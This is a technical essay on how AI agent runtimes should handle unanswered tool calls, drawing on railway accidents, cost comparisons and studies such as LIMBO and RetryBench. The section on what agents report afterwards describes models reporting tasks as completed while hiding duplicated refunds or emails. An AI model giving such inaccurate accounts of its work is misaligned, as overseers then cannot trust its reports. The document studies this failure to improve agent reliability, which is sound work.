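This offers two lessons for a runtime. First, the end-to-end argument applies again, so evidence about a refund must come from the payment service, not from a layer in between. Second, the runtime needs its own history. If it sent a refund request at noon and the service's list is empty at 12:05, the two records conflict, and the runtime should not resolve the conflict by discarding its record of the request.

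### Bad Aibling, 2016

On 9 February 2016, two regional trains collided head-on on a single-track line in Bavaria. The collision killed 11 people and injured 90, one of whom died two months later, according to the official report, Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018).

The protection worked, and would not let the dispatcher clear the signal at Bad Aibling because he had already cleared a train to come the other way from Kolbermoor. According to *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling* (Pachl, 2019), an analysis by a German professor of railway engineering, the dispatcher assumed too quickly that the equipment was faulty. He used the substitute signal to let the train out, and used another at the next signal along the line. The equipment imposed a condition on each substitute signal, one concerning the points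 and the other the track before the signal, but neither checked for an oncoming train.

When he realised his mistake, he made an emergency call, but he used a button that reached only staff working along the track. Calling the trains required a separate button.

The dispatcher had been playing a game on his phone, and the criminal case concentrated on that. Pachl agrees that the game distracted him but does not consider this a sufficient explanation. The control panel did not show in which direction trains could use the single line, and it lit up only part of an occupied section. A 1984 instruction had called for additional direction controls in older installations of this kind when funds allowed, but it set no deadline. The rule book explained what to do once a dispatcher had identified a fault, but not how to find out whether there was one.

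Under Swiss rules, if a signal will not clear, the dispatcher must assume that somebody has forgotten an operation or that there is an operational reason. The dispatcher may treat the problem as a fault only after ruling these out. The German infrastructure company adopted the same wording in 2018.

Overriding had not become a habit either. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung counted 12 uses of the substitute signal in roughly the three months before the accident, including two for the train that crashed, and found good reasons for the other ten. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the next override will be safe.

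The Swiss rule applies almost unchanged to an agent's runtime. When a runtime correctly holds a refund instead of resending it, it looks much like a stuck runtime to a support worker with an angry customer on the phone. The worker should presume that the hold has a reason, and the screen should show that reason, such as "a request for this refund went out at 12:00 and its outcome is unknown".

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

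A red signal keeps the next train out of a section but does not affect the train already in it. Similarly, a runtime that fails closed holds back the second refund request and the email to the customer, so the comparison works well for repeated and dependent actions. It also fits a policy check before the first call, when nothing has left the runtime yet.

The railway comparison fits less well when the doubtful action may already have done the damage, because railway practice has much more to offer on preventing the next movement than on dealing with past effects. If two trains are in one section, stopping them may still prevent a collision. But if an agent may have emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, stopping the agent does not bring the file back.

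An idempotency key that the service enforces is a good counterpart to the single-line token. Both make a conflict impossible by design, so nobody has to judge what happened. But the token works because a physical object cannot be in two places, whereas anyone can copy a key, so it works only if the service checks it. The token also lets trains through one after another, while the key is meant to prevent any second execution. Finally, a key can expire before the outcome is known, which a token cannot do while the train is on the line.

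Stopping is a good default for trains because a stopped train is usually stable. Even a stopped train can become dangerous, though, because air brakes slowly leak. In 2013 a parked oil train ran away and killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, after its locomotive was shut down and the air pressure in its brakes fell. Stopped workflows are often much less stable. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight and stops before booking the hotel, somebody else may take the last room. The designer therefore has to work out what will change while each workflow waits, and how soon.

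The largest difference is that a train is easier to detect than a refund. It is a heavy metal object that stays on the rails, and if all else fails, somebody can walk along the track and look. Once staff have found a section empty, it stays empty as long as they keep trains from entering at either end. An empty list of refunds gives no such assurance, because the original request may still take effect later, and the shop does not control what enters the payment company's ledger.

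*Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025), a European study of automated train operation, relies on safety systems that are independent of the software driving the train, such as train protection, which prevents the train from going too fast whatever the driving software does. In an agent, the model corresponds to the driving software and the runtime to the train protection, provided that the runtime's checks do not rely on the model's judgement. The driving software's quality still matters. Even after allowing for the other safety systems, the study could not conclude that the lowest safety standard was good enough for the driving software.

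### What stopping costs a railway

On a busy line, one stopped train quickly delays others. The timetable for the Clapham line had twelve trains in the half-hour before the accident, so a ten-minute stop would have delayed about four more trains. Trains that keep moving under restrictions also lose time. At the Washington Metro's 14 mph limit, a mile takes more than four minutes, compared with about 65 seconds at 55 mph.

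False alarms cause problems of their own. Each week, the Metro's control centre received about 5,000 alarms, or roughly 30 an hour, for circuits that showed "occupied" with no train there. It received another 3,000 for circuits that seemed to show "vacant" under a train. Because there were so many, the Metro classified both kinds as minor, and the software acknowledged and deleted them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. A single right-side failure is harmless, but with this many, staff learn to ignore the warnings that would reveal a wrong-side failure. Most of the alarms came from about 100 of the network's 3,000 or so track circuits, so repairing those could have prevented most of them.

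German railways have faced pressure to relax their fallback procedures for the sake of punctuality. Pachl replies that these procedures are meant for rare situations, and that if they noticeably delay trains, the problem is that the equipment fails too often. The same reasoning applies to a payment service that leaves hundreds of refunds on hold every day. Repairing the connection or adding idempotency keys would reduce the holds without the added risk of duplicate refunds that would come from loosening the rule.

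Agents have one advantage over trains here, because a stopped train blocks every train behind it on the same track, but holding one customer's refund need not delay another's. After an isolated timeout, the runtime needs to hold only the affected refund and whatever depends on it. Suspending all refunds may be justified if the whole payment service is failing.

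## Choosing for each action whether to stop, repeat or carry on

The designer has to decide for each kind of action what the runtime does when no answer comes back. A railway can apply one rule to every train because a collision is always worse than a delay, but an agent's actions differ too much for a single rule. Repeating a refund costs the shop $200, while a second alert takes only a moment of an engineer's attention. A missed alert, however, can do far more damage than a missed refund. The designer has to make these decisions before the first call, because some of the safe options need preparation.

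Six questions, taken in order, lead to a decision:

1. Is it harmless to repeat the action? If so, the runtime can repeat it.
2. Did the first request carry an idempotency key that the service honours? If so, the runtime can repeat the request with the same key.
3. Can a read-back settle what happened, and also whether anything may still happen? If so, the runtime queries the service and acts on the answer.
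4. Can a later action undo the effect, and at what price? This largely determines what a duplicate costs.
5. What does it cost if the action never happens?
6. Does stopping do damage of its own? This is part of what it costs to hold the action.

A "yes" to any of questions 1 to 3 normally decides the choice. Otherwise, the designer has to compare the drawbacks of each option. The answers apply only to a particular use of a tool, because the same mail server may send newsletters, password resets and job offers.

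### Actions that are harmless to repeat

Most reads are harmless to repeat. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, would let the runtime repeat read-only calls freely and give writes a smaller retry budget. A smaller budget limits duplicates, but a single retry can pay a refund twice, so the system still has to determine whether a write is safe to retry at all. Reads can also have consequences. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, notes that a read can disclose protected data, and some data providers charge for every query.

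Some writes, which engineers call idempotent, are harmless to repeat because they set a fixed state. Marking a ticket as closed has the same result whether the runtime does it once or three times, whereas adding $200 to a balance does not. Idempotence is separate from reversibility, which is one reason Trofimov and Novikov reject a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deleting a file, for example, is idempotent but may be impossible to undo.

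Even an idempotent write can do harm if the value has changed in the meantime. Suppose the runtime sets a price to $40 and gets no response, and a colleague then raises the price to $45. Repeating the request puts the price back to $40, and so does the original request if it arrives late. A conditional update prevents most of these overwrites. In Li's simulated ticket tracker, the caller can include the ticket's expected status, and the tracker rejects the update if the actual status is different. A late or repeated request then fails instead of overwriting newer work, unless the ticket has meanwhile returned to the expected status.

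### Keys and read-backs that count

A service may accept an idempotency key but ignore it. Li's simulated posting tool accepts a key for several social networks, but only Mastodon uses it. The designer therefore needs to check whether each destination uses the key. The answer may be in the documentation, or the team can send the same request twice from a test account and count the posts.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the current version, makes this more pressing. When a response stream breaks, the request in progress is lost and the client must reissue it as a new request with a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). This doesn't make the repeat safe, because the service can't use the new ID to recognise it. The client therefore has to include an idempotency key in the tool's arguments. A client that reissues every broken call without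 such a key fails open. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

The same revision lets a server interrupt a tool call to ask for a confirmation or a missing detail. The client then sends the original call again with the answers attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The outcome of the first call is known, because the server asked for the repeat. But if the server did part of the work before asking, it has to recognise the second call or it will do that part twice.

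A read-back is good enough only if it can distinguish an action that is still in progress from one that has failed permanently. When the answer is lost, *KedgeFlow* records the status "Unknown" and queries for evidence about that particular attempt, without sending the operation again. The tests of this part used scripted answers, so they don't show how often a real service would supply the evidence.

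### The RetryBench rule

Liu and colleagues combine the conditions on keys and read-backs into a single rule in RetryBench. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that repeating this operation with this key cannot create another effect. It is also justified if the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended without an effect and cannot act later. In symbols:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

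Here a is the proposed repeat, including its key if it has one. The runtime's observation is o, and c is what the service guarantees about its evidence and about repeats. W(o, c) is the set of all situations that fit both o and c. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∀w means "for every situation w". Terminal means that the first attempt is over, and EffectFree means that it changed nothing. ProtectedReplay holds only if the repeat uses the original key with the same operation and details, while the service still stores that key.

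Suppose the runtime checks a list of refunds that updates with a delay and finds nothing. The first attempt may have ended without paying, may still be running, or may have already paid. Under the rule, a retry without a valid key is justified only if every possible situation is terminal and free of effects, so the empty result isn't enough. If the payment company confirms that it has discarded the request and paid nothing, the runtime may send the refund again. With a valid key, the runtime doesn't need to check the list.

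The set W must not be empty. Suppose a service promises that its status reports are final, reports that a refund has failed, and then reports it as paid. No situation fits both the reports and the promise, so W is empty. In logic, any statement about "every situation" in an empty set counts as true, so code that applied the formula without checking for an empty set would permit the retry when the evidence contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues require the caller to reject the inconsistency instead.

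Under this rule, whether a decision is justified doesn't depend on its result. A retry without a key or proof is unjustified even if the first request turns out to have failed and the customer got exactly one refund. Liu and colleagues use the rule to score language models, but ordinary code can also apply it.

The formula identifies safe retries, but it has no term for operations that are harmless to repeat without a key. It also doesn't account for how bad each outcome would be, and an unsafe retry can still be the best choice if a duplicate hardly matters.

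### Whether the effect can be undone

Without a key or proof, the harm a mistake does depends partly on how much of it somebody can undo. Designers of agent runtimes differ on which effects count as reversible. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an effect is reversible only if the runtime can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. By that definition, sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from somebody else's storage are irreversible. *Atomix* (2026), which groups tool calls into transactions, counts a refundable purchase as reversible at a cost. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which undoes the effects of programs that fail on a cloud platform, also counts a payment as reversible if it has a documented cancellation or refund.

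A refundable purchase is therefore reversible in *Atomix* but irreversible by the definition in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*. The stricter definition is more useful after a timeout, because undoing the purchase depends on a seller whose service has just failed to respond. The looser one is useful for estimating how much harm a duplicate would do. If an agent may have booked two hotel rooms with free cancellation, somebody can cancel the extra one in a few minutes, provided they notice it before the deadline.

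*Atomix* and *AtomicFaaS* also separate actions that can wait. *Atomix* holds back emails, transfers and physical actions until the whole workflow is ready to commit. *AtomicFaaS* has a class of deferrable actions, such as sending a confirmation email, whose effects the program doesn't need to compute its result. In the shop's case, the refund email would go out only after the payment service had confirmed the refund, so a payment timeout could not leave the customer told about a refund that hadn't happened. Sending the email could still time out, however.

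Some actions cannot be delayed or undone. *AtomicFaaS* logs these actions before sending them, but its guarantee does not cover them. For these actions, the designer has to compare the consequences of stopping, repeating and carrying on.

### What holding can be worth

The following comparison uses invented prices and does not come from a published study. Let p be the probability that the unanswered action took effect or still will. D is the cost of a duplicate, O the cost of an omission and H the cost of holding the action until the doubt is settled.

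- Repeating the action costs pD on average, because it does harm only if the first attempt takes effect.
- Assuming success costs (1 − p)O, because it does harm only if the first attempt never takes effect.
- Holding costs H in either case.

Holding costs the least only if H is lower than both pD, the cost of repeating, and (1 − p)O, the cost of assuming success. As p rises from 0 to 1, the cost of repeating rises from 0 to D, and the cost of assuming success falls from O to 0. The lower of the two costs is therefore highest when they are equal. This happens at p = O/(D + O), where both are DO/(D + O). So holding never costs the least if H is DO/(D + O) or more.

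This ceiling is always below the smaller of D and O, but at least half of it. A designer can often skip the formula, because holding is not worthwhile if a staff check costs more than the cheaper of the two errors. If H is below the ceiling, holding is the cheapest choice when p is between H/D and 1 − H/O.

| Action | Duplicate (D) | Omission (O) | Repeating is cheaper than assuming success if p is below | Ceiling for H |
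|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 refund | $200 | $15 | 7% | $13.95 |
| Page to an on-call engineer | $1 | $5,000 | 99.98% | just under $1 |
| Production deployment | $8,000 | $2,000 | 20% | $1,600 |

**The refund.** In this case, the payment service has no idempotency keys or has already deleted the key. A valid key would have settled the matter at question 2. An omission costs only $15, for a second complaint and some goodwill, because the shop owes the $200 either way. If a member of staff can check for $5, holding is the cheapest choice for any p between 2.5% and 67%. If the check takes half an hour and costs $15, holding is never the cheapest, and the shop saves money by recording the refund as paid and waiting for the customer to complain, unless p is below 7%.

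A designer should be uneasy about that conclusion because the sum counts only the shop's costs. Suppose one customer in ten never notices that the money is missing, and the designer counts that customer's $200 as a loss too. O then rises by $20 to $35, and the ceiling rises to $29.79. The $15 check now pays for itself if p is between 7.5% and 57%. The shop has to decide whose losses to include, and that choice can matter more than any of the probabilities.

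An agent monitoring a web service tries to page the engineer on duty, but the paging service doesn't respond. Even if the page almost certainly went through, with p at 99%, repeating it costs 99 cents on average, while assuming success costs $50, so the runtime should send the page again. The RetryBench rule would call this retry unjustified because it may well create a duplicate, but here a duplicate does much less harm than a missed page. The runtime still needs a limit on retries, because engineers who get a hundred pages in a row learn to mute the alarm, and a repeat through a service that is down will probably fail too. After a few attempts, it makes more sense to try another channel, such as a telephone call.

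**The deployment.** A second deployment that starts while the first is running may leave servers on different versions or apply a database change twice. If the runtime carries on and the deployment never happened, the team will believe a fix is live when it isn't. If an engineer can check whether it happened for $100, holding is the cheapest choice for any p between 1.25% and 95%. At $1,000, holding is still cheapest between 12.5% and 50%. The runtime should therefore hold, without interrupting a deployment that may still be running.

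### When stopping does damage

A deployment that stops halfway can leave some servers on the new version and others on the old one, and an interrupted data migration can leave records in two formats. Stopping actions like these partway can be worse than finishing them or never starting. The runtime should make its checks before the first step and then let the action finish, or reverse it in an orderly way, even if doubts arise after it starts.

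A connection failure can stop such an action even though nobody chose to stop it. Under the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, a server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. If the network drops the stream while a tool is updating the sixth of twelve servers, the tool may stop there. It is safer for the tool to start a background job that doesn't depend on the connection. The client can follow the job through the protocol's tasks feature, which the July 2026 revision moved into an official extension.

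Sometimes the designer can make it less harmful for an action to stop partway. *AtomicFaaS* mentions inventory holds, where a shop reserves an item first and then either completes the sale or releases the item. If the runtime stops after the reservation, the item is unavailable for a while, which is much better than the shop having sold something it cannot deliver.

H also includes overhead that doesn't depend on the particular action. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared ways of protecting agents' tool calls under ten classes of artificial faults on a single machine. The full runtime, which kept durable records and reconciled doubtful outcomes, had about one-seventh the throughput of a runtime that failed open. A simpler version that also failed closed, but kept no durable records, had measured throughput no lower than that of the fail-open runtime. This suggests that most of the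 slowdown came from recording and recovery rather than from refusing to act. When the full runtime could not record its evidence, it left actions unresolved for somebody to deal with later.

### Where the sum misleads

A shop can't determine p from a single timeout, but it can estimate it from past cases. If 30 of its last 1,000 unanswered refunds turned out to have gone through, p is 3%, and repeating costs $6 on average. That estimate may not apply today if most of those timeouts came from broken connections and today's come from an overloaded server that is slowly working through its queue. If p is now 90%, the same retry costs $180 on average. The ceiling is more reliable because it doesn't depend on p. With it, the shop can tell that a $40 review of a $15 problem is a waste whether or not the request went through.

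A designer should not take p from a benchmark either. RetryBench gives equal weight to the three situations behind an empty search result, so an unprotected retry creates a duplicate in two cases out of three. Liu and colleagues chose these weights for scoring, not as estimates of how often each situation occurs.

Failures also happen in clusters. If the payment service has an outage, 500 refunds may time out within an hour, and all of them may have the same outcome. When the service comes back and works through its queue, a runtime that has resent every request pays $100,000 too much. A shop that can't absorb such a loss can't rely on an average of $6 per retry. The cost of holding also changes during an outage. If checking one refund takes ten minutes, checking 500 takes more than 83 hours, and customers wait longer as the queue grows, but a single export from the payment company's ledger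 might settle all 500 at once. The designer should work out H for a bad day as well as for an ordinary one.

Some losses are hard to quantify, such as the harm from repeating a dose of medicine or sending a second dismissal letter with different terms, but the formula still gives some guidance. As D, the loss from a duplicate, grows without limit, the ceiling on investigation approaches O, the loss from an omission, because the runtime can always avoid a duplicate by stopping. If a duplicate is intolerable and an omission does little harm, the runtime doesn't need an extensive investigation as long as it never repeats the action. If both errors are intolerable, the formula sets no limit on how much effort is justified to find out whether the action took effect. A person should then decide, with the fastest route to reliable evidence prepared in advance.

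### Accepting a limited risk

Banks take a middle course between holding everything and letting everything through when a cash machine loses contact with the bank and cannot check a customer's balance. Refusing all withdrawals would protect the bank but leave customers without cash, and paying out any amount would invite abuse. Many machines therefore allow withdrawals up to a limit, for example $200 in total, and refuse anything beyond it. They can still accept deposits, which never overdraw an account. When the connection returns, the bank adds up the deposits and withdrawals, which give the same balance in any order. If the account has gone below zero, the bank can charge a fee and expect repayment.

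A shop could give its runtime a similar allowance. The runtime might resend an unanswered refund of up to $20 once, without evidence that the first attempt failed, until the resent refunds in one outage total $200. It would hold everything else. The shop could then lose at most $200 to duplicates in that outage, whatever the value of p and however many requests succeed or fail together, which removes the two worst weaknesses of the cost comparison.

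The limit works only if all the agents draw on the same allowance. Ten disconnected cash machines with separate limits of $200 could pay out $2,000 from one account, and ten copies of a runtime could do the same with refunds. The runtime also has to record each action it lets through, or nobody can find the duplicates afterwards. A bank can charge the account holder, but a shop that asks a customer to return $20 may only annoy them, so the shop should set the limit at an amount it is prepared to lose.

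With the cash machine, the uncertainty arises before it acts, as it does when a runtime's policy check is out of service. A limit can also cap losses after a timeout, but only those caused by what the runtime does next.

### What tools declare about themselves

Much of the information for the six questions has to come from the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets servers describe each tool with four optional hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world.

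To examine how servers use these hints, Trofimov and Novikov queried all 9,234 remote servers in the protocol's official registry in July 2026. Of these, 4,838 returned tool descriptions, covering 98,291 tools in total. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the census shows what servers declare, not how the tools behave. Overall, 74% of tools had at least one hint, but one publisher raised that figure by supplying 45% of all the tools and setting all four hints on each. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints.

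| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hint | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint that applies, because the tool is not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Even a complete set of hints is enough to answer little more than question 1. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, none of the hints supplies an idempotency key, a way to query the outcome or a way to undo the effect. The destructive hint is also easy to misread, because the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's software kit defines a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things. A tool that sends emails or creates refunds could be called non-destructive by that definition, although its effects are hard to undo and repeating the action would send another email or create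 another refund.

If a tool declares nothing, the protocol's defaults are that a client should assume the tool makes changes, that these may be destructive, that repeating a call is not safe and that the tool reaches the outside world. In a blog post on the hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. A runtime should therefore take the answers to questions 1 to 4 as "no" for such a tool, and hold any call that gets no response until somebody has supplied better answers to those questions.

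A declaration can also be false. The same post warns that a server labelled read-only can still delete the user's files, and under the protocol, clients are not supposed to rely on hints from servers they don't trust. The runtime can safely use such a hint to add safeguards, for example by asking for confirmation before running a tool marked destructive, but it should not retry an action because an untrusted server has marked it as harmless to repeat.

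*KedgeFlow* keeps this information on the operator's side, in a versioned description of each tool. The description covers how serious the consequences of the tool's actions are, which resources those actions may compete for, and whether a separately authorised action can reverse or offset their effects. The operator's policy sets the requirements, and a newly discovered tool's declarations cannot lower them.

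The operator has to answer questions 5 and 6 in any case, because the harm from omitting an action or stopping halfway depends on what the tool is for. The runtime treats a paging tool without hints like any other tool that may be dangerous to repeat. Under the defaults, it would hold an unanswered page, and the engineer would sleep through the outage unless the operator had specified in advance that a missed page is far worse than a second one.

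## Whether the model can be left to decide

A designer could let the language model decide how to respond to the timeout instead of writing a rule for every tool. The model's context includes the tool's description, the customer's complaint and the agent's earlier steps. The model can query the payment service, wait, ask a member of staff or send the refund again. In 2026, several research groups tested what models do when given this choice. Li's study is the most detailed, with 25,930 test runs, or episodes.

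Li built six simulated services, for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, database records and software deployment, and called the environment LIMBO. Nine models from five companies carried out twelve kinds of task in it, such as billing several customers for an invoice and then telling the finance team. In most episodes, one of the agent's calls went wrong in one of twelve ways. Some faults, such as a rate-limit error, were clear, while others, such as a timeout, left the outcome unknown. The agent could query most services, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who knew what had happened and answered after 15 minutes. At the end, a program compared a record of everything the services had done with what the task required. An episode counted as an exactly-once success if the task was complete and nothing had been done more times than required.

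### Faults that a check can settle

When the service executed the request but the network lost the response, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes. They usually queried the service before acting, found that the request had gone through, and moved on. Their duplicate rate rose to 8% when the service executed the request but returned a 500 error. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of the lost-response episodes and 47% of the episodes with the misleading error. In one of the episodes with the misleading error, GPT-5.4 mini got a 500 error for an email that had already gone out and immediately sent it again.

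This caution rarely kept the agents from finishing the task. When a request had never executed, they completed the task in 99% of episodes and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

Across lost answers, misleading errors and half-finished batches, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain, and the tools' guarantees, such as whether they accept a key, accounted for 30%. A better model therefore helps substantially with these faults.

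Leaving the decision to the model works best with clear instructions and documentation. Every task in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the weaker models' duplicate rate on these faults rose from 29% to 51%, and the stronger models' from 4% to 7%. In a separate test with a wider mix of faults, removing the notes on how far each service's listings lag raised duplicates from 22% to 34%.

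Agents also need a way to check whether an action took effect. Li describes an experiment by Sun, *Did It Happen?* (2026), in which five models received identical timeouts whether or not the action had taken effect. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

### Faults that a check cannot settle

The six strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of late-commit episodes and 74% of double-delivery episodes. The table shows the share of each model's episodes that had a duplicate. The last column covers all faults, including those that never executed.

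| Model | Lost answer, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit | Double delivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
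| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete data) | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

In one late-commit episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on the simulated LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts and, when it did not find the announcement, posted it again, as a careful engineer would. But the original went out 90 seconds after the agent first sent it, so the retry created a duplicate.

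Agents that waited longer did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute before sending the request again created a duplicate. Nearly all of them used a service whose listings lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the timeout. Suppose a request to send an email times out after 30 seconds, but the email goes out at 90 seconds. If the Sent folder lags by two minutes, the email appears there at 210 seconds. An agent that waits two minutes from the timeout checks the folder at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends a second email. Agents that never sent the request again succeeded in 83 of 84 episodes.

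The rates there are almost the same for eight of the nine models because a double delivery produces no error. Most episodes without a duplicate involved tools that accept a key or are harmless to repeat.

For late commits and double deliveries together, the tools' guarantees accounted for 81% of the explainable variation and the choice of model for 8%. Li had planned only a combined analysis of all these faults, in which the model accounted for 9%, and added the split later. There was good reason to split them, though, because Li's proof that checking alone is not enough applies to late commits but not to lost answers.

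### What waiting costs

A runtime can also impose a wait instead of leaving it to the agent. Li tested a rule that intercepts a repeated request, waits until a set time after the original request, allows for the listing's lag, and then checks. The test used four models and late commits with both fixed and variable delays. Each cell gives the share of exactly-once successes and the average episode length in simulated minutes.

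| Rule | Fixed delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
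| Agent decides, every write accepts a key | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

Waiting two minutes beat even the keys when the delay was short and known. When the delay was unpredictable, waiting an hour made episodes about 55 times as long as they were with keys, and fewer of them succeeded. Li also tested a hypothetical runtime that could see requests in flight and wait exactly as long as necessary. It succeeded in 99% of episodes but took 19.5 minutes on average, so bad guesses about the delay explain only part of the slowness.

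### What keys change, and who sends them

In the ordinary version of LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept an idempotency key. Li made a second version in which all eleven do, and described the new parameter in each tool's documentation. Across four models, this change alone lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9%, and double-delivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, without being told to.

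The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. In 432 cases, agents retried after a late commit with the original key, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created a duplicate.

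Other experiments suggest that agents reuse keys less reliably than in LIMBO. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that *When to Cross the Rubicon* (2026), a study of agents that crash around a tool call, found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. Trofimov and Novikov also ran a pilot on 17 failed pieces of code with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They made the model label every write with an identifier, and their software returned the stored result whenever an identifier was repeated. This did not reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code.

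The agent's task probably explains part of the difference. In LIMBO, the agent repeats a single call, and the original call and its key are still in the conversation. In the pilot, it rewrote a block of code and had to recognise that a line in the new version was the same operation as one in the old. A service should therefore accept keys, but the runtime shouldn't rely on the model to reuse the same key when it repeats an operation.

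### Layers that undo the model's care

The software around the model can also make matters worse, because many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout or a server error. When Li added up to three such retries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The library resends the request before reporting the failure to the model, so the model has no chance to check whether the first request ran. The four models in this test scored between 59% and 79% without the retries and between 48% and 51% with them. A company that pays for a careful model but leaves its library's default retries on therefore loses most of the benefit. Retrying only after rate-limit and "temporarily unavailable" responses, which in LIMBO mean that the request never ran, did no harm.

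Li also wrote a guard, a layer of fewer than 200 lines that checks before letting an identical request through, attaches keys where a tool accepts them, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised the weakest of the four models from 59% to 76%, but with GPT-6 Sol, duplicates on late commits rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's message said that it would check before any identical retry. After reading it, the model asked the operator in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%, and checked and retried in 88%, up from 59%. But the guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in flight.

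An unreliable read-back did similar damage. The following figures are for writes that are unsafe to repeat, and cover lost answers, misleading errors, late commits and partial batches. The strong models created duplicates in 31% of episodes when the service's listing lagged, 28% when it was up to date, and only 13% when there was no listing. The models relied on the listing when there was one, but without one they asked the operator in 87% of episodes.

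Designers should still keep read-backs. When the network lost only the answer and the agent checked before acting, duplicates occurred in 0.8% of episodes with an up-to-date listing and 13.4% with a lagging one, so an up-to-date listing is clearly worth having. The 13% figure also rests on a single tool, posting to the simulated X, and on an operator who always answers correctly within 15 minutes, which few support desks can match. Agents in other settings will still use a read-back if they have one, so its limits matter as much as its existence.

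The choice of agent program made little difference to the duplicate rate. Li ran the same models in a minimal loop and in three command-line programs that turn a model into an agent: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The rate was between 26% and 30% in all four.

### What agents report afterwards

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also left the list of uncertain operations empty, although the final report form called for one. Some of these reports are excusable, because after a double delivery the agent has seen only success. The report in the Claude episode is not, because the agent reported completion despite a timeout. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the Rubicon study also found that reports of completion hid duplicated effects in 30 live runs, and that the scoring program of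 a well-known benchmark, τ²-bench, accepts a duplicated refund as correct.

So the agent's closing message is not evidence about the refund, and a team that judges its agents by completed tasks will not notice the duplicates. The models also showed little sign of taking more care with writes that could not be undone. They repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference is too uncertain to show that they were less careful with irreversible writes.

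### Work that agents leave undone

LIMBO's agents mostly erred by duplicating actions, but agents in other tests often left them undone. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna requests for an invoice, a ticket or a payment whose first attempt had timed out. The status query was accurate and the service honoured the original key, so resending a missing request was safe. When the first attempt had never executed, the two models completed the job in only 39 of 576 episodes.

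The instructions caused the failures by asking for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment. In a follow-up, Retinraj added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" meant the final effect and not the number of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol went from completing none of the 144 jobs to completing all of them, and GPT-6 Luna went from 10 to 132. With a step-by-step procedure for checking and retrying, both completed all 144. Under the original wording, GPT-6.1 Sol had typically checked the status once and stopped without sending the invoice, even though the check showed that it didn't exist. Bad advice in some of the error messages doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-6.1 Sol also completed none of 72 jobs with plain messages.

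In LIMBO, the instructions also asked for each action to happen exactly once, and agents completed 99% of the jobs whose first request had not executed. Two tests with similar instructions and closely related models gave nearly opposite results. A team that leaves this decision to a model therefore needs to test its own instructions, both with a request that never executes and with one whose answer gets lost.

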